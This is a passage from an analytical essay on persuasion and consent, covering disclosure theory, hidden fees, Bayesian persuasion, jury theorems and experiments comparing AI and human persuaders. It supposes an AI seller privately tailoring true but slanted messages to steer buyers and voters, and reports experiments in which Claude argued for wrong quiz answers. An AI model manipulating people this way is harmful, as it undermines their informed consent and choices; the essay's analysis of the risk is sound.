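Sellers of good products have a reason to prove their quality, so buyers can infer low quality when a seller offers no proof. Autor imagines paintings worth anything from $0 to $100,000 to their owners and 1.5 times as much to buyers, with a free and reliable appraisal available. If everyone whose painting is worth $75,000 or more to them gets it appraised, the remaining paintings are worth $56,250 to buyers on average. Owners whose paintings are worth more than that to them now want appraisals too, and the average for the rest drops to about $42,200. This continues until only the owner of a worthless painting has no reason to get an appraisal.

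The process is less complete if disclosure is expensive. If an appraisal cost $5,000, owners would not get one for paintings worth less than $10,000 to them, and those paintings would not sell.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied when a decision-maker can get all the relevant facts from people who want to influence the decision. They considered persuaders who provide verifiable information, so their analysis fits a truthful seller well. A listener who is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the persuader's preferences may not need a competing persuader. Competition is generally not enough for a listener who lacks that sophistication or knowledge. But if the persuaders' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the listener's need for sophistication and knowledge,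 much as a juror can rely on each lawyer to expose the weaknesses in the other's case.

Two solar companies are not opposed in this way. Each would happily tell the householder what is wrong with the other's lease, but neither wants the householder to conclude that panels are a bad investment. An electricity supplier has more reason to argue that they are.

A seller's silence is also harder to interpret when the seller may have nothing to report. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product tests are occasionally inconclusive. When the seller says nothing, the buyer cannot tell whether the product did badly or the tests were inconclusive. A seller with a poor product can therefore stay silent and leave the buyer thinking the product is slightly better than it is.

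Real people are also less suspicious than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which one player had private information and could choose whether to disclose it to another. Players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback. Shoppers get plenty of feedback on groceries they buy every week, but not on something they may buy only once, such as a solar panel lease.

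### Why scepticism works less well against better reasoning

Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model has a lower projected lifetime cost, including fuel. A sceptical customer might ask which other models he left off the chart, or what he assumed about fuel prices. But to ask the second question, the customer has to realise that the comparison depends on fuel prices.

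The solar seller stated every figure, so no payment information was missing that might have made the householder suspicious. The householder made the mistake in their own arithmetic, and $21,600 looked like a correct answer. A used-car buyer knows that the seller has better information about the car's quality, so they can lower their offer. But a buyer who reasons less well than the seller may not know that they have missed anything.

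A very capable seller probably would not offer a lease that was bad for the seller, so the householder could still be suspicious of any offer. But a lease can be good for both sides. To adjust for the seller's ability, the householder would have to estimate how often such sellers lead customers into mistakes and how much those mistakes cost. They would still sign bad leases if they guessed too low, and turn down good ones if they guessed too high. Refusing to deal with any seller that reasons better than they do would be safe, but honest sellers would lose customers too, as the owners of good cars do in Akerlof's market.

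A seller's reasoning ability can also change which sales techniques are worth using. Wojtowicz points out that few economists have focused on how much work it takes to generate persuasive messages. A human salesman can't spend a week searching for the best eight facts to tell one household. If an AI system can do a reasonable search in seconds, buyers who learned to be wary of human salesmen may underestimate how carefully it has chosen what to tell them.

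### Why a rival may not educate buyers

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) shows why competition may not stop companies from profiting from their customers' mistakes. Even if advertising is free, a rival may not win those customers by pointing the mistakes out.

In Gabaix and Laibson's example, it costs Hilton $100 to provide a hotel room. Guests who don't think about extras when they book spend $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which cost the hotel nothing to provide. In a competitive market, Hilton therefore advertises rooms at $80. A rival called Transparent charges $100, offers free extras, and warns everyone about Hilton's. A guest who heeds the warning can now book at Hilton for $80 and avoid the extras by bringing a mobile phone and taking taxis. If this inconvenience is equivalent to $10,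 Hilton costs the guest $90 in total, which is still less than Transparent's $100. Gabaix and Laibson use the term "curse of debiasing" for this result, in which Transparent educates Hilton's customers but doesn't win their business.

The result depends on how many guests are unaware of the extras. Extending the hotel example with their formula for competitive prices gives these figures:

| Share of guests who are unaware | Hilton's room price | Total cost to an unaware guest | Total cost to an aware guest, including inconvenience |
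|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 | $100 | $90 (one newly educated guest) |
| 60% | $88 | $108 | $98 |
| 40% | $92 | $112 | $102 |

If 60% of guests are unaware, the rest still prefer Hilton to Transparent's $100 room with free extras. If only 40% are unaware, they are too few to subsidise Hilton's cheap room, and aware guests prefer Transparent. Aware guests switch when the unaware share falls below the cost of avoiding the extras divided by their price, which here is $10 ÷ $20, or half.

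In the 60% case, unaware guests pay more than the room costs to provide, and aware guests pay less than it costs. The aware guests therefore don't protect the others and have a reason to prefer that the others stay unaware.

Unlike a guest, who can skip the minibar, a householder can't avoid the annual rise in the lease. But Gabaix and Laibson find that firms also hide unavoidable charges if some customers remain unaware of them. Suppose a rival offered a fifteen-year lease at a flat $148 a month, which also totals about $26,600. Householders who multiplied each starting payment by 180 would think the rival's lease cost about $5,000 more. If the rival explained the other lease's annual rise, those who followed the explanation would have little reason to switch, because the two leases cost about the same. Those who didn't follow it would still choose the one that started at $120. The rival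 would do better if its lease were cheaper overall, but it would still lose customers who compared only the first payments.

Some economists thought competition would keep companies from hiding costs. Gabaix and Laibson quote Carl Shapiro, who argued in 1995 that manufacturers could profit by telling customers the total cost of owning their equipment. His argument holds if all customers are rational, because they would assume the worst about any price a company hid. It is less convincing for printers. Over a printer's life, ink cartridges cost about ten times as much as the printer itself, but in a study Gabaix and Laibson cite, only 3% of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer.

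Customers can learn from experience. Suppose each hotel guest encounters the extras three times, and unaware guests pay twice before they start avoiding them. Under Gabaix and Laibson's extended formula, hotels can then sustain the practice if more than 75% of guests are unaware at the start, rather than 50%. Longer-standing bank customers do pay less in add-on fees. But new customers keep arriving, people forget, and companies invent new charges. Learning helps even less with a fifteen-year lease, because most householders who discover the mistake have already signed.

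### Persuasion with facts that both sides have

A seller can also influence a decision by interpreting facts the buyer already has, without hiding anything. This differs from Bayesian persuasion, in which the persuader chooses what evidence the listener will see. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) analyse persuaders who propose a "model", an account of how past data came about and what they imply for the future. They assume that listeners find a model more compelling the better it explains the data, given the listeners' existing beliefs.

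For example, a householder thinks there is a 50% chance that electricity will become much more expensive. Their bills were level for three years and then jumped. Suppose a cold winter caused the jump, and this pattern had a 10% chance of appearing whether or not prices were about to climb. The bills then give the householder no reason to change their mind. But the seller suggests that long price rises tend to start with a jump like this. On the seller's account, the pattern had a 40% chance of appearing if prices were about to climb and a 5% chance if they weren't.

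Under the seller's explanation, the chance of seeing those bills is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5%, or 22.5%. Under the true explanation it is 10%, so a householder who judges explanations by how well they fit the bills will prefer the seller's, even after hearing both. Their estimate of the chance that electricity will become much more expensive then rises from 50% to 20 ÷ 22.5, or about 89%, even though the bills are accurate and the householder already had them.

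A persuader can shift a listener's beliefs only so far. By Bayes' rule, a model's fit cannot exceed the listener's old estimate divided by their new one. A seller who wanted to raise an estimate from 10% to 90% would have to use a model with a fit of 11% or less, and many other explanations would fit the data better. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe this as a trade-off between fitting the data and moving the listener's beliefs.

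Competition doesn't reliably produce the right interpretation either. A rival could tell the householder that the bills would have looked the same whatever was about to happen to prices. This explanation fits the bills perfectly and leaves the householder's estimate at 50%. That would be an improvement here, but if the bills really had been the start of a long climb, the householder would have learned nothing from them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that competition tends to neutralise the data. Rival sellers may therefore reveal a hidden fact and still leave the buyer unable to tell what it means.

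The most persuasive interpretation depends on what the listener already believes, so a persuader with many listeners does better if it can tailor its messages and send them privately. A television advertiser has to choose one interpretation for everybody, whereas an AI seller could give each household a different one, with no rival present to question it.

Such a seller may still help the buyer on balance. Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide the effect of persuasion into an information component, the gain from replacing the listener's own account with the true one, and a framing component, the effect of then replacing the true account with the persuader's. A householder who had never thought about future electricity prices might gain more from thinking about them than they lost from the seller's slant. But Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people judge interpretations by fit. Someone who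 remembered that the seller was paid for each signature might discount even a well-fitting account.

### How few people read the terms

All this concerns buyers who are trying to work out what a deal is worth, but many buyers never look at the terms. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers for retail software opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it at most. The agreements were easy to open, so Bakos and colleagues concluded that the effort of reading and understanding them was what deterred shoppers.

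Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 people to join NameDrop, a social network they had made up. Its terms of service allowed it to share users' data with their employers and the US National Security Agency, and to take their first-born child as payment. About 98% of participants missed these clauses. An adult reading at average speed would have needed at least 15 minutes to read the terms, but participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them.

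These results probably overstate how careless people would be with a solar lease, which costs much more than most software. Skipping the terms can also be reasonable. Someone joining a social network may assume that the terms are standard and that no court would enforce an outrageous one. But that person is relying on courts and other customers for protection and has not given informed consent to the terms.

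Obar later argued that companies share the blame because they design sign-up pages that let people agree without opening the policies. He and Oeldorf-Hirsch call this design a mechanism for manufacturing consent. They use the phrase in a looser sense than the one that applies to the solar lease, because an "I agree" button makes agreeing easier without anyone choosing arguments to persuade the user.

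### When reputation, informed minorities and returns are enough

Defenders of ordinary commerce can reply that not every buyer has to understand what they buy. Akerlof himself described several institutions that make up for buyers' ignorance. A brand name lets customers retaliate by not buying again. He suggested that restaurant chains do well beside American highways because travellers who don't know the area can rely on the name. Licences give buyers similar assurance about doctors and barbers.

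Reputation works best when customers discover the quality of a product soon after buying it, and then buy again or tell others. Someone who eats a bad hamburger knows it within minutes. The householder's payments rise by only a few dollars a month each year, so they could take a long time to realise that the lease is losing them money. Even then, they might blame the weather or their own use of electricity. If the AI seller had also told each household something different, neighbours who compared experiences might not find a common complaint.

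Customers who discover a deception may not complain effectively. In four studies of how people respond to contracts formed through fraud, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019, *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*) found that clauses people had not read when they signed had a significant and harmful psychological effect on them once they discovered the deception. If the clauses make customers think they have no case, companies will receive fewer complaints than their conduct warrants.

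Another defence is the "informed minority" hypothesis, which Bakos and colleagues set out to test. In a competitive market, a company that can't tell careful buyers from careless ones may offer everyone decent terms to keep the careful ones, but only if there are enough of them. Suppose a company makes $50 on each sale, and a harsh clause would earn it another $1 from each customer. If two buyers in every 1,000 read the clause and leave, the company loses $100 and gains $998. The clause would stop being profitable only if about 20 in every 1,000 left. So the readers Bakos and colleagues found would deter very little by themselves, although one journalist who reads the terms and publishes a warning could have much more effect.

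The defence also depends on the company treating all customers alike. If an AI seller could recognise careful customers from their questions, it could offer them a better price or a fuller explanation without changing anything for the rest. Shopping experiments can test how well AI systems steer individual buyers, but the theory only requires the systems to separate careful customers from careless ones often enough to make the harsh terms profitable.

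Returns and guarantees are more promising because they can work even if the buyer follows none of the seller's reasoning. A right of return helps if the fault shows up before the right expires, as with shoes that don't fit. A guarantee can last longer and, as Akerlof notes, moves the risk to the seller. The solar company could promise to refund the difference if the householder's payments over fifteen years exceeded their savings. Someone would still have to measure the savings in a way the householder could check. But a company that expected the household to lose about $4,600 on the lease would expect to refund that amount, so it would be reluctant to make the promise. A householder could ask for this guarantee without calculating anything, and should be suspicious if the seller avoided answering.

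## What elections assume about voters, and how persuasion can defeat it

A householder can refuse a lease, and may be able to cancel one they regret, but a voter can't do either with a government. People who voted against the winner or didn't vote have to obey the same laws as everyone else, so it is not obvious that an election obtains anyone's consent.

### Whether a vote is consent

John Locke based legitimate government on consent in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), although few people have ever expressly agreed to be governed. He argued that the rest consent tacitly, and that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its roads has agreed to obey its laws while there.

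David Hume objected, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), that staying in a country is a sign of consent only if people think their allegiance is a choice, and most believe they owe it by birth. He added that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages can't really choose to leave. Hume compared this peasant to someone who wakes up on a ship at sea and would drown by leaving it. He still thought consent was the best foundation a government could have, but he believed governments had very seldom had it.

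Voting looks more like consent than residence does, because it is deliberate, but it does not show that voters have agreed to be governed. They can rarely choose to have no government, and many vote for whichever candidate they dislike less. Prisoners who elect one of two guards to run their wing have not agreed to be in prison. A vote is therefore a contribution to a joint decision rather than a waiver like the signature on a lease. That decision may bind people for some other reason, such as everyone having had an equal say.

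Some philosophers still think consent matters to legitimacy but look for it outside elections. In *Consent and Political Legitimacy* (2016), Amanda Greene argues that a regime is legitimate to the extent that its subjects actually judge that it governs them well, provided that their judgement meets a minimum standard. This avoids Hume's objection, since someone who cannot leave a country can still approve of how it is run. But it makes persuasion more important, because a government that could talk its subjects into approving of it would produce its own legitimacy, unless the minimum standard ruled this out.

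### What "manufacture of consent" has meant

This worry is about a century old. In *Public Opinion*, Lippmann (1922) argued that advances in "the manufacture of consent" amounted to a revolution in the practice of democracy. He wrote soon after the First World War, in which the British government and press had built support for the fighting with lies, including stories about German "corpse factories" (The Bulwark, *Public Opinion at 100*). His argument applies even when nobody lies. Citizens cannot observe most of what they vote on, so they respond to a picture of the world that other people have put together, and whoever selects the facts has a large influence on what the public wants.

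Edward Bernays, a pioneer of public relations, applied a similar idea to business and politics. His essay *The Engineering of Consent* (1947) describes how to research an audience, choose themes and time a campaign so that people support a programme. He considered this part of the democratic freedom to persuade. He also thought that leaders often could not wait for the public to understand an issue, so his version directly contradicts the understanding view.

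In *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky used the phrase for a process that needs no persuader. They argued that American news tends to favour the government and large companies because of who owns the media, who pays for advertising, which officials supply the stories, how powerful groups punish unwelcome coverage, and the anti-communism of the time. An editor could be sincere and still print a slanted selection of stories.

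Readers disagree about whether Lippmann was recommending the manufacture of consent or warning against it, but he was pessimistic about voters and wanted independent experts to give officials better facts. Of the three meanings, his comes closest to manufactured consent in the solar lease, where one party selects true statements for their effect. In Herman and Chomsky's account of the media, no single party's choice of messages decides the outcome.

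### Condorcet's jury theorem

Elections may still work even though, as Lippmann argued, hardly any voter understands the issues well, because a majority can be much more reliable than its members. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published this argument in 1785.

His theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct by some standard independent of the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its two assumptions:

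- **Competence:** each voter has the same chance of being right, and it is above one half.
- **Independence:** whether one voter is right gives no information about whether another is.

If both hold, the chance that the majority is right rises as the (odd) number of voters grows, and approaches certainty. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right in 21.6% of cases and exactly two are right in 43.2%, so the majority is right in 64.8%. In a large group, even a tiny individual advantage or disadvantage has a big effect.

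| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 51% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 48% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 48% |
| 101 | 58% | 34% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 10% |
| 10,001 | 98% | Less than 0.01% |

A persuader therefore needs to mislead each voter only slightly. If each voter's chance of being right fell from 51% to 48%, the majority in an electorate of 1,001 would go from being usually right to being rarely right.

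### Why one persuader also damages independence

A secret ballot prevents people from copying each other's votes, but it does not make their votes independent in Condorcet's sense. Voters read the same reports and share many assumptions. A misleading report deceives many of them at once, so their errors no longer cancel out.

Mathematicians have modelled this with an opinion leader whom each voter copies with some probability. Suppose that 1,001 voters are each right 51% of the time, and that a persuader who is right half the time wins over 100 of them. The average voter's chance of being right falls only from 51% to 50.9%. If the voters still decided independently, that would lower the majority's chance of being right from 74% to about 72%. But the 100 followers all vote the same way, and that is almost always enough to give the persuader's option a majority. The majority is therefore right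 only about 50% of the time, and the other 901 voters add almost nothing to its accuracy.

If the persuader still persuaded a tenth of the electorate, adding more voters would not help. A persuader who was right 80% of the time would improve the result, raising the majority's chance of being right from 74% to about 80%. Following a good source is often sensible, even though it makes votes less independent. Persuasion is dangerous when the persuader's choice of side has little to do with which side is right.

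Sending each voter a different message would not make their votes independent again. An AI system might talk to one person about taxes and another about hospitals, but if every conversation pushed towards the same vote, the conversations would all have a common cause in the persuader's aim.

One attempt to rescue the theorem requires votes to be independent only once their common causes are taken as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voters may then fail to be competent. If they have all read the same misleading report, one person's mistake may tell us nothing more about another's, but most of them are likely to be wrong. A more modest version of the theorem requires only that voters face helpful evidence more often than misleading evidence. The majority still becomes more reliable as the electorate grows, but only up to a limit, roughly the chance that the evidence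 voters share is not misleading. A persuader who controls that evidence therefore has more effect on the result than any increase in turnout.

### Ignorant voters, shortcuts and systematic mistakes

Defenders of elections have another reason not to worry about uninformed voters. If 901 of the 1,001 voters flipped a coin and the other 100 knew the right answer, the coin flips would roughly cancel out and the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time. But if those 100 had all been misled into choosing the wrong answer, the majority would be just as likely to be wrong.

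The economist Bryan Caplan's main objection, in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), is that uninformed voters do not guess at random. He compared the public's beliefs about the economy with those of economists and found that the two differed in consistent directions. For example, the public was more hostile to foreign trade and more worried about job losses from new technology. Caplan thinks people indulge such beliefs because a single vote almost never changes the result, so being wrong does the voter no harm. If the 901 uninformed voters in the example were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right less than 1% of the time, even with the 100 informed voters.

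The comparison with economists is open to question, because economists can share biases too and much of what people vote on concerns values. But the mathematical point holds however we measure the bias.

Other political scientists reply that voters can do well with very little knowledge if they use shortcuts. In *Shortcuts versus Encyclopedias* (1994), Arthur Lupia studied a 1988 California ballot with five competing proposals on car insurance. Voters who knew few details, but knew which proposals the insurance industry supported and understood whose interests it was promoting, voted much like those who knew the details well.

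Such a voter delegates part of the decision, like a patient who trusts a doctor without reading the form. The shortcut works because the voter knows who is speaking and what they want. A persuader who hid the industry's involvement, or arranged for a group voters trusted more to endorse the same proposal, could use the shortcut to mislead the people who relied on it. The evidence for shortcuts therefore supports the view that voters are competent under ordinary conditions, but it doesn't show that they would remain so against a persuader who understood which shortcuts they use.

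The philosopher Jason Brennan draws a more drastic conclusion in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that people have a right not to be subject to incompetent political decisions, just as a defendant has a right not to be judged by a jury that ignored the evidence. He therefore takes seriously the idea of epistocracy, in which more knowledgeable citizens have more political power, perhaps through extra votes for those who pass a test.

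A jury theorem can support this proposal, since adding voters who are much less competent can make a group's majority less reliable. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people judge politics better than others but denies that anyone can identify them beyond reasonable doubt. People without a vote could then fairly object to being ruled by those who had one. A test might also select voters with similar educations and similar blind spots, which would raise average competence but reduce independence. In a smaller electorate, a persuader would also need to win over fewer people. In the example with 100 followers, the persuader determined the result although 901 people voted independently. If only 101 people could vote, about ten followers would give the persuader a large influence, though not complete control.

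### How a truthful prosecutor doubles the convictions

In these examples, voters go wrong because they are ignorant, biased or too trusting. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how a persuader can influence a listener who makes no mistakes.

In their main example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, while a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to question and which tests to order, and must then report the full result honestly. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

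Consider 100 such defendants, 30 of them guilty and 70 innocent:

1. With no investigation, the judge acquits all 100, because each is probably innocent.
2. With a perfect investigation, the judge convicts the 30 who are guilty.
3. The prosecutor instead designs an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, but also does so for three-sevenths of the innocent.
4. It therefore points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones.
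5. A defendant in this group of 60 has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict.
6. The other 40 are all innocent, and the judge acquits them.

The judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty. Half the convictions are wrong, even though the judge has not misread any evidence. The judge has a 60% chance of believing that a defendant is 50% likely to be guilty and a 40% chance of believing that the defendant is certainly innocent, which averages out to the original 30%. Bayes' rule, which describes how a rational person should revise a belief in light of evidence, fixes this average, but the prosecutor can still choose how beliefs spread around it. The prosecutor arranges for the evidence either to prove innocence, so that no guilty defendant goes free, or to make guilt just likely enough for the judge to convict.

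The investigation does not help the judge. By acquitting everyone, the judge would have decided 70 cases correctly. After the investigation, the judge still decides 70 correctly, by convicting the 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones.

A stricter judge would get more information from the prosecutor. If the judge required an 80% chance of guilt, the prosecutor could get at most 37.5 convictions per 100 defendants, because the 30 guilty defendants would have to make up at least 80% of those convicted.

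The example depends on the prosecutor being unable to hide a disappointing result. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and that drug companies must register trials in advance. Campaigns usually face no such duty. But a persuader who can't commit to disclosing every result gains no more from a rational listener, because the model gives an upper limit on what any form of communication could achieve with such a listener. Real people also seem to respond roughly as the model predicts. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye tested it in an experiment with one persuader and found that persuaders used noisy investigations and listeners followed their suggestions.

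The convictions are not a clear case of manufactured consent. Their number depends on what the prosecutor chose to investigate, but the judge decides with an accurate understanding of the evidence. However, the judge has no say over which questions the prosecutor asks. Voters are often in the same position, since they can't commission their own study of a proposed tax or transport scheme.

### How a public report can leave most voters worse off

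A persuader facing several voters has an extra advantage, because it needs to persuade only enough of them to win. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) analyses a politician who designs a public study of a proposal before a vote. Everyone sees the result and interprets it correctly.

Their simplest example has three voters, whom we can think of as three districts of a town voting on a tram line with one station. The station is equally likely to end up in any district. The district that gets it gains 1.1, after paying its share of the cost, and each of the others loses 1. With no further information, each district expects to lose 0.3 on average:

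(1.1 − 1 − 1) ÷ 3 = −0.3.

All three therefore vote against the line. They would also reject it if they knew where the station would be, because the two districts without it would outvote the third. The mayor, who wants the line, commissions a survey that identifies only one district where the station will not be. Suppose it rules out the north. The other two districts now each have an even chance of getting the station and expect to gain (1.1 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.05, so they outvote the north. Whichever district the survey rules out, the other two approve the line.

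The survey is accurate and everybody votes sensibly, yet the line passes every time and leaves each district 0.3 worse off on average than it would be without a survey. The mayor gets the line passed by giving each possible majority just enough hope to vote for it.

Alonso and Câmara prove that under simple majority rule, a politician's optimal study never makes a majority of voters better off than deciding without it, and sometimes makes a majority worse off. A majority can be left worse off even if all voters would agree about the proposal once they knew the facts. For instance, they might all want the proposal if it worked, but disagree about how bad each of two possible failures would be. The politician can then design a study that reassures some voters about one failure and the rest about the other.

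The districts could try to protect themselves by agreeing in advance to reject the line unless the survey gave the exact location. But once the survey ruled out the north, the other two districts would both want to break the agreement. A rule requiring all three votes would be easier to enforce, and no survey could then get the line approved, because at least one district would always expect to lose.

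Requiring more votes forces the politician to provide better information, just as a stricter judge does, but it also makes good proposals easier to block. If voters rank the possible outcomes in the same order and would agree once they knew the facts, each voter does at least as well under unanimity as under any other rule. A committee or jury can require unanimity, but a national electorate can't, because one stubborn voter could block everything.

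These results apply when voters have no information of their own. One local newspaper could ruin the mayor's plan if it found out where the station was going.

### Whether rival persuaders cancel out

Elections usually have at least two sides, and many people think the competition protects voters. The prosecutor's example shows how. Suppose a defence lawyer who wants as few convictions as possible can also order tests. Among the 60 defendants who look guilty, the lawyer orders a test that conclusively identifies one guilty person and reveals nothing else. The remaining 59 include 29 who are guilty, or about 49%, so the judge acquits them all. The prosecutor then has a reason to order more tests on those 59. As long as any defendant's guilt is uncertain, one side can gain from more testing, so the process ends only when the judge knows the truth.

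This works because both sides can investigate freely and their interests are opposed, as in the favourable case Milgrom and Roberts describe. Wu and Ye observed some of this effect when they added a second persuader who spoke after the first. Together, the two revealed more than a single persuader did, and the first used noisy investigations less.

Other results are less encouraging. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) analyses several persuaders who each promote their own proposal. Each reveals more as the number of rivals grows, but reveals everything only in the limit of infinitely many rivals. Most elections have two or three serious candidates. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that an extra persuader can leave the listener worse off if disclosing verifiable information is costly,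 because each side may reveal less when it expects the other to disclose some of the information.

Rivals may also be unequally persuasive. The jury theorem example helps show how much this matters. Suppose one persuader still has 100 followers and backs the correct option half the time, but a rival now always backs the opposite option.

| Followers among 1,001 voters | Chance that the majority is right |
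|---|---|
| Neither side has any | 74% |
| 100 for one persuader, none for the rival | 50% |
| 100 for one persuader, 50 for the rival | 56% |
| 100 for each | 71% |

Two equally effective persuaders nearly cancel each other out, so the independent voters decide the election again. A rival who is half as effective restores only about a quarter of the lost accuracy. An opposing campaign would therefore offer limited protection if the other side had a much more capable AI system. Experiments are needed to measure how many votes such a system could win.

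Even equal persuaders may cancel each other out without informing anyone, as in the last row of the table, where the two blocks of followers offset each other. Rival interpretations can also neutralise good evidence along with bad, as they can in markets.

Rival candidates may both prefer to avoid an issue. If both plan to cut pensions, neither gains much by raising the subject, so a pensioners' group or a newspaper would have to do it. A campaign also can't answer claims it doesn't know about, which may include what an AI system tells a voter in private.

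## How persuasive AI systems are compared with people

Competition between persuaders protects buyers and voters better when the persuaders are evenly matched, so it matters whether AI systems are more persuasive than people. Researchers can now compare the two directly, at least in text conversations.

### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, participants rate how much they agree with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a persuader, and then rate it again. Their ratings may also change for reasons other than persuasion, such as having thought about the question for longer, so researchers randomly assign some participants to a control chat about an unrelated topic. If both groups start at the same average agreement, and the average is 63 after the persuasive chat and 50 after the control chat, the effect is 13 percentage points.

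An average effect of 13 points could mean that everyone's opinion shifted a little or that a few people changed their minds completely. It also measures opinion rather than consent, since a householder who becomes 13 points more favorable toward solar panels may still not sign a lease. Some experiments get closer to consent by measuring people's quiz answers or how much money they give away.

### From single messages to conversations

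Early language models were about as persuasive as ordinary people. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, describe several experiments in which written arguments by OpenAI's GPT-3 were about as persuasive as those by online workers. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, found that GPT-4's messages on divisive American political issues rivalled those of human experts and were more persuasive on some issues.

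In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) arranged 600 short debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The 900 participants debated either GPT-4 or each other, and in half the debates one side knew the other's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. When GPT-4 had this information and the two were not equally persuasive, it was more persuasive than human opponents 64% of the time. Without the information, GPT-4's lead was too small to distinguish from chance.

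Salvi and colleagues originally claimed that personal information about its opponents made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive, but they withdrew this claim in an *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. They now estimate that the information raised the odds of greater agreement by 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 3% fall to a 128% rise. The study therefore does not establish that the information made GPT-4 more persuasive.

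Participants in these debates had to argue for one side, which may have made them harder to persuade. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) instead paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. Human persuaders earned money by steering quiz-takers towards a particular answer, right or wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model made by Anthropic, had the same task.

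| Persuader | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right one | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

These figures roughly measure how much control a persuader has over the answer, which is what matters on the more defensible version of the gap view. Claude could move the share of correct answers across a range of about 27 percentage points, compared with 16 for human persuaders. But Claude was allowed to say false things, and a truthful system would probably have a narrower range.

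Claude's lead over people in getting its answer chosen also shrank during the quiz. It was about 13 points at the first question and fell by about one point with each further question. Quiz takers who had confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong answers were less likely to follow it afterwards, but someone who signs one solar lease has no earlier rounds to learn from. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall lead over people, although it was better at arguing for wrong answers.

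*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, including the debates and the quiz, with 17,422 participants in total, and found almost no difference between AI and people. AI was ahead by 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Results varied widely between studies, and more than half of the comparisons used single messages rather than conversations. AI did better in conversations in an analysis that also allowed for the topic and the model, but Hölbling and colleagues warn that they had too few studies to be confident of this. Their search ended in May 2025, and several of the studies used GPT-3, so the average is a poor guide to newer systems.

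### Against laypeople, canvassers and champion debaters

The most thorough comparison so far, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found that AI was clearly more persuasive than people. The researchers ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations in total, and registered their plans before collecting the data. In the first three experiments, paid online participants discussed one of ten UK policy proposals with either a person or an AI system, without being told which. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The AI systems were recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information.

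The researchers made an effort to find and motivate good human persuaders. Besides a random sample of online workers, they recruited the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and canvassers from a UK fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations. They also recruited debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policies that everyone argued for.

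| Human persuaders | Hourly pay, before bonuses | Preparation | Effect on agreement (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 | Three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | About eight hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
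| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | £30 | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Every group except the random laypeople also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters earned about £8 to £10 more per conversation, depending on how persuasive they were compared with the AI.

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them. It also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have said in their place. After coaching, they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 percentage point, which could be due to chance. The 4.1-point lead in the table is the AI systems' lead over the coached debaters in the same experiment. Before coaching, that lead was 6.0 points.

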